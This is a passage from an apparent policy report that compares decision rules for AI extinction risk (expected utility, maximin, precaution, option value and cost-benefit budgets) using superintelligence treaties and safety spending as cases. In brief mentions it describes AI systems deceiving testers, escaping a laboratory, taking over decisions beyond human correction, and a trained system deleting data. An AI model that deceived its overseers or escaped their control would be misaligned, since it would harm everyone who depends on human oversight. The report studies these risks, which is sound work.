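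They also question why a planner should settle for "good enough" when she could look for the policy that does best across the models. The choice of standard matters a great deal in the table, where Never is perfectly acceptable at 1 and unacceptable everywhere at 2. One defence of "good enough" comes from voting theory. If each model is like a voter who approves of some policies and rejects others, the planner can choose the policy with the most approvals without comparing how strongly the voters feel. This suits a minister whose advisers use incompatible models, although the policy with the most approvals might still end in extinction if the minority is right.

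### The case for leaving p(doom) out of policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use these probabilities in any of the ways described above. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and no accepted theory of it, from which to estimate a probability. Insurers, by contrast, estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the paths of asteroids from well-tested physics. Estimates of extinction by AI therefore rest on personal judgement, which looks more scientific than it is when expressed as a percentage. Hinton would partly agree, since he told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess".

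A good record on other forecasts doesn't solve the problem. Forecasters earn their reputations on questions such as elections, which are settled soon and where neither outcome is very unlikely. If one forecaster gives extinction this decade a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million, and nothing happens, their scores will be almost identical. The figures can also mislead. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) noticed that the panel's report presented one result as the probability of rapid progress, when the question had asked what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the wording. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that a figure like "more than 10%", from Anthropic's head of alignment science, gives authority to a claim that no data support.

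Narayanan also co-wrote the LEAP report, so he doesn't object to forecasting as such, but he does object to basing burdensome restrictions on numbers that nobody can test. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Kapoor instead recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from AI and recover from it, whatever form it takes. Examples include better defences against cyberattacks, protection for whistleblowers and systems for reporting accidents. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed firms, which they think would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

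Much of this is good advice at any level of p(doom). The LEAP experts' median estimate is a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and resilience is the right response to such events. It helps less against a launch that kills everyone, because no one would be left to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that such a launch is very unlikely, which may be true but is itself an estimate of the risk.

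The minister faces the same difficulty if she rejects all the estimates, because she still has to decide whether to grant the licence. Suppose she grants it but refuses to discuss probabilities. In the worked choice, if ten years of work would have halved the extinction risk, her decision makes sense only if that risk is below about 2%. If the work would have cut the risk by only a tenth, the threshold is about 9%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more broadly that subjective estimates remain useful for setting priorities even though nobody has an objective probability.

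Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest against policies that depend on an exact figure. A tax or safety budget calculated from a p(doom) of 10% would be five times too large if the true risk were 2%. To choose between Launch and Delay, the minister only needs to know whether the risk is above a few per cent and whether more time would reduce it appreciably. The minister can look for evidence on the second point without settling the first, for instance by checking how quickly researchers have learned to detect deception in existing systems.

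## A treaty to halt superintelligence: maximin and the precautionary principle

A government that distrusts every estimate of the odds could ignore them and use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin fits the proposal for an international ban on superintelligence, because the ban's supporters want to prevent extinction even if people lose great benefits.

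### What the ban would cover and how it would end

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Signatories would promise not to build superintelligence, to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from building it, and to stop work that materially advances towards it.

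*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version led by the United States and China. It would forbid anyone to train an AI system using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor training above 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement notes that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, starting with GPT-4, so the limit is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for that 2023 model. People could keep using existing systems. Governments would move large groups of AI chips into monitored buildings and restrict research that makes training more efficient. As a last resort, members could attack facilities where someone was building superintelligence.

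The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition in a single sentence and gives no details about enforcement. It has 71,390 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Politicians have since taken up the idea. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the American bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has set safety rules. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

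These proposals differ in how the ban would end. Under the public statement, it would end once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. Scher and colleagues would keep the ban until superintelligence can be built safely, which they say could take decades. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty has unlimited duration and sets no condition for lifting the ban, so to lift it, members would have to agree unanimously to amend the treaty. In the worked choice, their draft and the American bill are versions of Never. The other two resemble Delay, but the ban would end on conditions that might never be met, rather than after ten years.

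### When maximin is reasonable

Launch and Delay can both end in extinction, while Never keeps the present world, so maximin picks Never. It would do so even if the extinction risk were one in a billion and utopia were worth a million, because it ignores probabilities and every outcome except the worst.

Nobody could live by maximin, since crossing a road can end in death. The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to argue for his principles of justice, defended it only for situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for anything above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

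Stephen Gardiner, also a philosopher, built a precautionary principle for environmental policy on these conditions. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and another leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds and has little use for the extra $50 should choose the second. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise people could block any action by inventing a disaster.

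### Whether superintelligence meets the conditions

People with firm views about the odds don't need maximin. Someone as sure of extinction as Yudkowsky and Soares would choose Never over Launch because, if utopia is worth 10, Never has the higher expected utility at any extinction risk above 75%. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. That is an argument for a limit on acceptable risk, and it depends on the 10% estimate being roughly right.

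Maximin is better suited to people who think all such estimates are worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view, but they conclude that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of such risks. Tokson (2024) replies to them in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published in Lawfare. He argues that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetically modified food without exact figures, and that when a new technology carries a real but unquantified risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy with the best worst case.

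Tokson also thinks that experts can roughly estimate the risk by splitting it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Programs that already beat people at particular tasks can help them judge whether anyone will build superhuman AI. Past failures can help them judge whether it will pursue the wrong goals. For example, a system trained to sort data quickly deleted the data. Species that people or invasive animals have wiped out give some idea of what might follow.

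Suppose the three probabilities are 80%, 30% and 40%. The overall risk is then about 10%, but halving each probability reduces it to 1.2%. The method therefore gives a wide range, though that is still more information than maximin uses. Maximin also supports Tokson's recommendation less well than he suggests. He favours laws like California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers. Extinction would still be possible with such a law, so under maximin it is no better than no law. The better argument for it is that it might reduce a serious risk at low cost.

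Whether people have little to gain above the safe minimum depends on how good utopia would be. They have fairly little to gain under Jones's ceiling, where unlimited wealth makes a year of life only a sixth better, so the condition nearly holds. It fails if utopia is worth 10, or for anyone with a fatal illness that superintelligence might cure, because the minimum she can be sure of is an early death.

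A ban can also do harm beyond the loss of a possible utopia. Scher and colleagues accept that theirs would prevent some useful AI, burden industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian government. They would limit this harm by allowing narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. The American bill is broader. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would outlaw any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors said in September that current models have this ability.

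The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that whether to follow maximin depends on how much worse the worst case is than the alternative and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Under maximin, the technology would be banned, but the possible loss is too small to justify that, even if nobody knows the odds. Sunstein also points out that a society facing many dangers of unknown probability could spend everything on preventing those that might be catastrophic and have nothing left for a lesser disaster that is 90% likely.

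He rejects the common objection that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, because it assumes the chooser has probabilities, and maximin is meant for someone who has none. But he thinks complete ignorance of the odds is rare, and that the examples philosophers once gave as good cases for maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date. For superintelligence, his questions have conflicting answers, since the worst case is terrible and the loss from avoiding it could be enormous. He says no simple rule settles cases like this, though he considers strong precautions reasonable when catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

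### When the ban itself could end in extinction

If a war, an engineered pandemic or an illegally built superintelligence could wipe out humanity even under a ban, then Never's worst outcome is also extinction, however small the chance. The three options then tie, and maximin can't rank them.

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic could exclude some of these dangers, since even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It can't exclude the danger of a broken treaty, because one hidden project could kill everyone if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. They note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that North Korea withdrew from it. Enforcing a treaty could also start a war if it meant attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

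Sunstein suggests that when two options have similarly bad downsides, people who don't know the odds should prefer the one with the much better upside. Applied to this tie, his advice favours Launch over Never. A one-in-a-million chance of a broken treaty would then be enough to turn the case for a ban into a case for launching. That is absurd, so the government needs at least rough probabilities.

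Suppose a broken treaty would lead to a rushed launch with a 20% extinction risk. If utopia is worth 1.2, the ban is better than Launch as long as its chance of breaking is below about 27%. If utopia is worth 10, even the rushed launch has an expected utility of 3.2, compared with 1 for a ban that holds. With those values, better inspections wouldn't strengthen the case for the ban, so its supporters would need to show that utopia is worth less or that the risk is much higher.

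### Minimax regret

Savage proposed another rule that needs no probabilities, minimax regret. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | If a launch would kill everyone | If a launch would bring utopia | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
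| Never, with utopia worth 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Never, with utopia worth 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The rule picks Launch over Never if utopia is worth more than 2, and Never if it is worth less. Unlike maximin, it takes the lost utopia into account, but it still ignores probabilities, and this is just as dangerous when it favors launching. With utopia worth 10, the rule picks Launch even if extinction is 99.9% likely.

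Adding Delay as a third option makes the rule look worse. An immediate launch might kill everyone when a later one would have brought utopia, so Launch's largest regret rises to 10. Delay's is also 10, because a catastrophe during the wait might prevent a utopia that an immediate launch would have brought. Never's largest regret is still 9, so the rule now picks Never. A government following the rule would switch from Launch to Never because of an option it doesn't choose, which is hard to defend.

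### Precaution and learning

The precautionary principle has more than 20 definitions, and Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, ranks some of them by strength. The weak form comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger form drops the cost-effectiveness condition and requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. The strongest form forbids the activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur, which, taken literally, requires 100% certainty. The *Statement on Superintelligence* falls between the two stronger forms, since it puts the burden of proof on developers but requires a broad consensus rather than certainty.

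Opponents of the precautionary principle propose an innovation principle. Its strongest form, nearly the opposite of strong precaution, lets people try new technologies by default and leaves society to deal with any problems later. Each extreme considers only one kind of mistake. Kaivanto prefers to weigh the loss from banning something safe against the loss from allowing something harmful. In the worked choice with utopia worth 10, the loss from banning a safe launch is 3 (the 4 that survival is worth, minus the present world's 1), and the loss from permitting a deadly one is 1. With utopia worth 1.2, the losses are about 0.07 and 1. Weighting these losses by their probabilities gives the same break-even risks as before, 75% and 6.25%. Weak precaution is therefore compatible with expected utility, and mainly stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing.

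Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring as a middle course between a ban and permission, for example through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of limited size and length. Worst-case reasoning can also support trials. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models a regulator who doesn't know how she and the developers will learn about a technology, and who wants the best result she can guarantee however that learning goes. Her best policy can be as simple as a tax on risky research plus a fixed quota on experiments. This makes sense when society can survive a failed experiment, but even one test of superintelligence might be fatal.

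Critics of precaution often complain that it prevents people from learning whether it was necessary. The economist Joshua Gans argues that some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess without real use, so slowing adoption makes little sense. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains that his argument depends on being able to withdraw the technology or repair the damage later. That is plausible for lost jobs, since governments can retrain people or tax the firms that gain, but not for a system that has taken control.

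Gans's argument is a stronger objection to the ban on intermediate systems. Scher and colleagues would stop developers from training larger models until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. But if researchers need larger models to learn this, as Bostrom expects, the ban could prevent the discovery that would end it. The MIRI agreement partly addresses this problem by letting its technical body authorise special training runs for safety research.

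### Keeping options open

A weaker principle supports caution without maximin's extreme results. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied choices such as whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could later restore. If people expect to learn more about its value, developing it now has an extra drawback, because they can no longer act on what they learn. The value of keeping that choice open is called option value.

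Suppose ten years of research would reveal for certain whether a launch would kill everyone, but would not make it any safer. A government could wait and then launch only if the answer was reassuring. Allowing for the 1% danger during the wait, the expected utilities are:

| | Launch now | Wait, learn, then decide | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia worth 10 | 3.6 | 3.66 | 1 |
| Utopia worth 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1 |

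Waiting ranks first in both rows, so people who disagree about utopia could still agree to wait. But if they learned nothing from the research, waiting and then launching would score 3.56 in the first row, slightly less than launching at once. The principle therefore supports a pause only when people expect to learn something during it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, base their case for gradual adoption on the same kind of learning. The best pace is typically slow at first and faster later, as society learns how great the risk of misuse is. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the technology can do more harm as it improves, which makes it more important to learn about the risk first. Rules that treat every industry alike help correct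 for the harm that firms don't bear themselves, but usually can't do so fully.

Their result gives some support to adopting AI cautiously across the economy, but not to a permanent ban. It is harder to apply to superintelligence, because gradual adoption limits the damage only if an early failure stays small. A hospital can stop using a faulty diagnostic program while other hospitals carry on, but a superintelligence that escaped from one laboratory could threaten everyone, however few firms had adopted it.

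The treaty's exit rules also affect option value. If members can lift the ban, signing keeps the choice open, while launching does not. But Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately make it hard to leave. A country must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and other countries may still attack it if it later tries to build superintelligence. One member could also block an amendment even if all the others were satisfied that a launch was safe. These rules protect against a reckless member, but they make a mistaken ban harder to reverse.

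The roughly 62 million deaths in each year of a ban are irreversible too. If an immediate launch has a 30% chance of bringing a utopia that would prevent most of these deaths, each year of waiting leads to up to 19 million additional deaths on average. A launch with a 10% extinction risk causes 800 million deaths on average, all at once. On this simple count, a ban that ended in a completely safe launch could last about 43 years before it caused more deaths than it prevented. The count leaves out how long each person would otherwise live, which Bostrom's estimates of the harm from delay include.

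Nobody could correct a launch that ended in extinction, so there is still reason to delay and accept some irreversible losses while researchers are learning. Once they have stopped learning, there is no reason to accept those losses, because people would keep dying during the delay with nothing gained.

### What a signatory would need to know

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use the decision to sign Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty to test a method for checking whether decision makers understand what they are deciding. They break the claim that building superintelligence would cause a catastrophe into four parts:

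- Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
- The resulting system would not be aligned with human survival.
- It could overpower human attempts to control it.
- The first lethal failure would be final, with no usable warning beforehand.

If a head of government is 90% confident of each part, given that the others hold, she puts the extinction risk at about 66%. If she values utopia at 10, expected utility still favours Launch over Never, because the break-even risk is 75%. If she values it at 1.2, she would need only a little over 50% confidence in each part to prefer Never. So even someone who finds the book largely convincing needs a view about how good utopia would be.

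Barrett and colleagues point out that she would also have to accept that a treaty is the best way to avoid the catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now. They think Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these two claims far less fully. To judge the claims, she would need to know whether other training methods could produce safer systems, whether her country could achieve anything by acting alone, and whether weaker AI might cause a catastrophe that the treaty would not prevent. She would also need to estimate what her country would lose if rivals refused to sign or cheated.

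She can investigate some of this. Researchers can test existing systems, and governments have long experience of arms control. Barrett and colleagues say that for superintelligence itself, experts can assess only the quality of the arguments. They recommend designing decisions so that people learn more as they go, for instance through gradual deployment. This is sensible for systems that people can switch off, but it assumes that developers know when to stop.

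The need to act now is the hardest claim to judge, because a ban on superintelligence may not stay possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also warn that monitoring becomes harder if chips spread more widely or more countries learn to make them. A government could track chips and develop inspection methods now, and decide on a ban later. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against such smaller steps, because they doubt that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late. For a government that doesn't share their confidence, these steps seem worthwhile, since they sacrifice far less than a ban would and keep one possible.

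## A public budget for AI safety: cost-benefit analysis

It costs money to track chips, develop inspection methods and research safety, and a finance ministry has to decide how much to provide. It can do this without settling whether anyone should build superintelligence, since supporters of both Launch and Never want any launch to be less deadly. Maximin can't set the amount, because no budget rules out the worst case. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) finds the same problem with policies against pandemics. Ministries usually rely on cost-benefit analysis, which values a programme's benefits and costs in money and favours the programme if the benefits are larger.

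### The price of a small risk

The main benefit of AI safety work is fewer expected deaths. Governments price this benefit using the value of a statistical life, which Jones took to be about $10 million in his growth model. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies mostly estimate this value by comparing wages in dangerous and safe jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

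If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual American GDP per head (about $85,000). Such a large sum is easier to understand given that the average American would gain a better chance of living another 40 years.

The workers in these wage studies face risks closer to one in 10,000, and the price they put on risk can't be scaled up indefinitely. Under the utility function from Jones's growth model, with γ = 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, someone would give up 5.7% of her consumption for the rest of her life to escape a one-off 1% risk of death. That is close to the 6% given by multiplying the risk by six. For a 10% risk she would give up 37.5% rather than 60%, because each sacrifice hurts more as she gets poorer. For a 50% risk, multiplication gives 300%, which nobody could pay.

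The price is also based on individual deaths, so it leaves out anything extra people would pay to prevent human extinction. A separate figure for extinction would have some precedent. Shulman and Thornley note that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have both recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents.

### From a price to a budget

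Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that someone will develop AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. In his model, the danger arrives on a single date some years away. Either everyone dies or the danger is over. Until then, society spends x on lowering the probability of extinction, δ(x), and should keep raising x until

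u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility people lose by consuming a little less. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much a little more spending lowers the risk, V is the utility of survivors' remaining lives, and β discounts that utility because it lies in the future.

Jones has to guess how well spending works. In his baseline, the risk is 1% if society spends nothing, and even unlimited spending could remove only half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, which takes the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger is ten years away, a life is worth $10 million today, and future generations count for nothing. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He also varies one assumption at a time:

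| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| Danger 5 years away | 16.9% |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

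The best budget depends most on the size of the risk and the share of it that spending can remove. As each dollar reduces more risk, the best budget first rises and then falls, because society can remove most of the removable risk for less money. If the risk is further off, people can spread the cost over more years.

Since all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations, with the initial risk between 0% and 2% and wide ranges for the rest. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, with few in between. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they don't mean that a budget of at least 1% of GDP has a 65% chance of being right.

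### What ten years of spending costs

The baseline budget fails a simple cost-benefit check because it would cost about four times what it is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and if a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person.

The likely cause is an error in the units. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but he appears to weigh the benefit against only one year of lost consumption. If we count all ten years of lost consumption and change nothing else, the best budget at a 1% risk is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. At 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP a year. At 10%, the risk of Launch in the worked choice, it is 15.8%, the figure Jones gives for a 1%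 risk.

The same correction changes the simulation results. By a rough calculation, some spending is worthwhile in about 15% of the simulations, or in about half if the initial risk can be as high as 10%. Jones's headline result, that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios even for selfish people, therefore doesn't follow from his assumptions. A ministry could still defend a budget that large, but only if it believed that the risk is several per cent or that spending reduces it more than he assumes.

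### Covid-19 and present spending

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so Jones suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

At these prices, the pandemic sacrifice is easy to defend. It cost about $3,400 a person, so it was worthwhile if it prevented roughly 115,000 deaths in the United States. But people knew that staying at home slowed infection, and there is no equally reliable precaution against superintelligence. Many people also stayed at home to protect themselves, but no one can make the launch of superintelligence safer only for themselves. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount to sacrifice.

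The pandemic is a better guide to what might count as spending, because most of the 4% was output that people never produced. Slowing AI down would have the same kind of cost. Jones's slides list a slowdown as a possible measure, along with concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medical research. A ministry that favoured Delay would have to include the lost growth in its budget, even if the Treasury spent nothing.

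Present spending is far below any of these figures. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risks from AI at under $100 million a year. That figure is now out of date. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 Britain alone announced an extra £120 million ($161 million) for its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before their release. The money is part of a package of about £600 million, and Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that the largest share will go to biosecurity.

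By comparison, private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). One per cent of American GDP is larger, at over $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Britain's $161 million grant needs to achieve very little to be worthwhile. Britain has about 70 million people. At $10 million a life, the grant breaks even if it takes about one in four million off the chance that they all die.

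### The price of complete safety

Growiec and Prettner ask what it would be worth to remove the danger altogether. In the 2026 version of their paper, they divide it into steps. AI that does every economically valuable task better than people has to arrive (p₁) and take over the main decisions (p₂). Its goals may conflict with human survival from the start (p₃), or they may suit people at first and go wrong later, when nobody can correct them (p₄). The chance of catastrophe is then

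p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a probability of 50%, this comes to about 19%. Halving the chance of a takeover would halve the total, but halving p₃ or p₄ alone would only lower it to about 16%, because either failure is enough. A ministry might therefore do better to fund ways of keeping people in charge than research on AI's goals, if both cost the same. But in this model, preventing a takeover also prevents explosive growth, because human decisions would slow the economy. Growiec and Prettner stress that their four probabilities are illustrative, and they know of no survey that has asked experts to estimate them.

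They try values of γ from 0.7 to 2. In the case they consider most realistic, with a γ of 1.5 and 30% growth, their planner tolerates an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, she would build the AI only if people had at least 196 years first. She would accept about a 1.2% chance that an AI nobody could correct would kill everyone after 50 years. If the yearly risk kept rising as people grew richer, she would never build the AI. At a γ of 0.7, by contrast, she would accept any immediate risk short of certainty.

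Growiec and Prettner calculate what she would pay for safety only at γ = 1, because at higher values she would give up almost everything or refuse to build the AI. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, she would pay 87.5% of consumption every year for ever. With 30% growth, the average utility of a future year, after discounting, is about 20.8, so a 10% chance of losing it all lowers the expected average by 2.08. Cutting consumption to an eighth lowers it by the same amount, because her utility function uses the natural logarithm of consumption, and the logarithm of one-eighth is −2.08.

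The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30% growth people would return to today's consumption in about seven years. Even if the immediate and delayed risks were only 1% each, she would give up about a quarter of consumption.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". The most a planner would pay for complete safety is only an upper limit on a sensible budget, though, because complete safety isn't available to buy. If spending another billion dollars would achieve nothing, she shouldn't spend it, however much she fears extinction.

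### A budget that voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate the US government could fund all of them for ten years for less than $400 billion, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. They assume the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade, which would save about 180,000 American lives on average.

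To be cautious, they value each life at only $7 million, put all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end, and discount at 7% a year. The benefit is still $646 billion, and about 80% of it goes to Americans already alive. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, the standard value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is over $8 trillion.

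The cost-benefit case for public spending on AI safety doesn't depend on concern for future generations, which Shulman and Thornley consider a political advantage. Many longtermists argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many future people would never live. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument could also justify taking money from pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, or to pay researchers not to develop risky technology, and voters would throw out a government that tried this. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens would pay, so it rarely justifies spending much more than they want to. American presidents have required agencies to use it for major regulations since the 1980s.

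They also think a government would lose little safety by funding only the measures that cost-benefit analysis justifies. Most of the best measures against extinction are also good ways to save lives now, and further measures would partly reduce the same risks. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of escaping this decade, and an escape has a 10% chance of ending civilisation. The total risk is 1%. Halving the chance of an escape removes half a percentage point. Also halving the chance that an escape ends civilisation removes only another quarter of a point.

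Shulman and Thornley would have the government fund projects that mainly help future people, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild, up to the amount citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion.

The democratic argument is convincing. The claim that little safety would be lost is less secure, because it assumes that returns on spending fall steeply, which nobody has measured. A ministry that counts only its own citizens will also spend too little, because a safer launch protects everyone. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would cost the United States more than it is worth to Americans, but several countries could share the cost and all gain.

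### Catastrophes missing from the analysis

Governments often leave such risks out of their calculations. Phillips-Robins found in 2022 that no public regulatory analysis in the United States had tried to put a value on regulating misaligned AI, reducing pandemics or preventing bioterrorism. Some of the climate models behind official estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide omitted extreme warming. The Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

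Leaving a catastrophic risk out of a cost-benefit analysis treats it as zero, which is usually a worse estimate than a rough guess. Phillips-Robins proposed that the White House add catastrophes to its guidance on analysing regulations and require agencies to report each year on the ones relevant to their work. Because that guidance covers only regulations, a research budget could escape the analysis, so he also drafted broader principles for every department.

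When a result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, he would have agencies require a plausible explanation in words of why the policy would work, as well as the numbers. As with Pascal's mugger, a larger promised benefit is a reason for more suspicion. Jones's 15.8% of GDP is a surprising result that deserves this kind of check. Officials who dislike a policy can always call the explanation implausible, so the requirement should apply equally to decisions to do nothing.

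### If the estimates are ten times too high

Published guesses about how much risk a given sum would remove differ far more than the monetary values governments put on a life. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the extinction risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume the same sum would lower the risk of catastrophe 20 times as much, though their package also covers nuclear war and pandemics.

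*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In the model, if customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received while the AI approaches its most advanced level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Gan notes that these figures rest on judgements about risk and are not estimates of its true size. A tenfold error in any of these models would be unsurprising.

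The largest budgets are not justified if the risk has been overestimated tenfold. Jones finds that the best budget is zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is one-fifth as effective. With his units corrected, even a ministry that assumes a 5% risk should spend nothing if the true figure is 0.5%. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the benefit of their package falls from $646 billion to about $65 billion, which is less than its cost. On their more generous assumptions, the benefit falls to about $800 billion, which is still twice the cost.

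Smaller budgets can be worthwhile with a much smaller reduction in risk. Even on the cautious assumptions, spending only the $10 billion for AI is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 65,000. If a ministry hoped for a reduction of one in 1,000 and got one in 10,000, the benefits would still be more than six times the cost.

In Jones's model, the first dollar is hardly more useful than the next, so the model can't show this. A ministry that picks the best projects first should get more from its early spending. In a rougher calculation, Jones assumes instead that each 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. With the same correction to the units, the best budget for a 1% risk ten years away is then about 0.18% of American GDP, or $56 billion a year. If either the risk or the effectiveness of spending is ten times lower, the best budget falls to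 $5.6 billion a year instead of zero.

The case for spending billions is therefore much stronger than the case for spending hundreds of billions. A ministry could begin with the smaller sum and increase it if the work produces results, such as better ways to detect models that deceive their testers.

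## AI as safe as air travel: fixed ceilings on risk

Aviation regulators set a maximum failure rate, and an aircraft design that exceeds it can't carry passengers, however cheap or fast it would be. Such a limit is a risk ceiling, unlike cost-benefit analysis, which lets a government accept a larger risk in return for a larger benefit. Many people say they want a risk ceiling for AI. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He says the risk from AI is 4,000 times that of aviation based on expert forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times based on AI experts' estimates.

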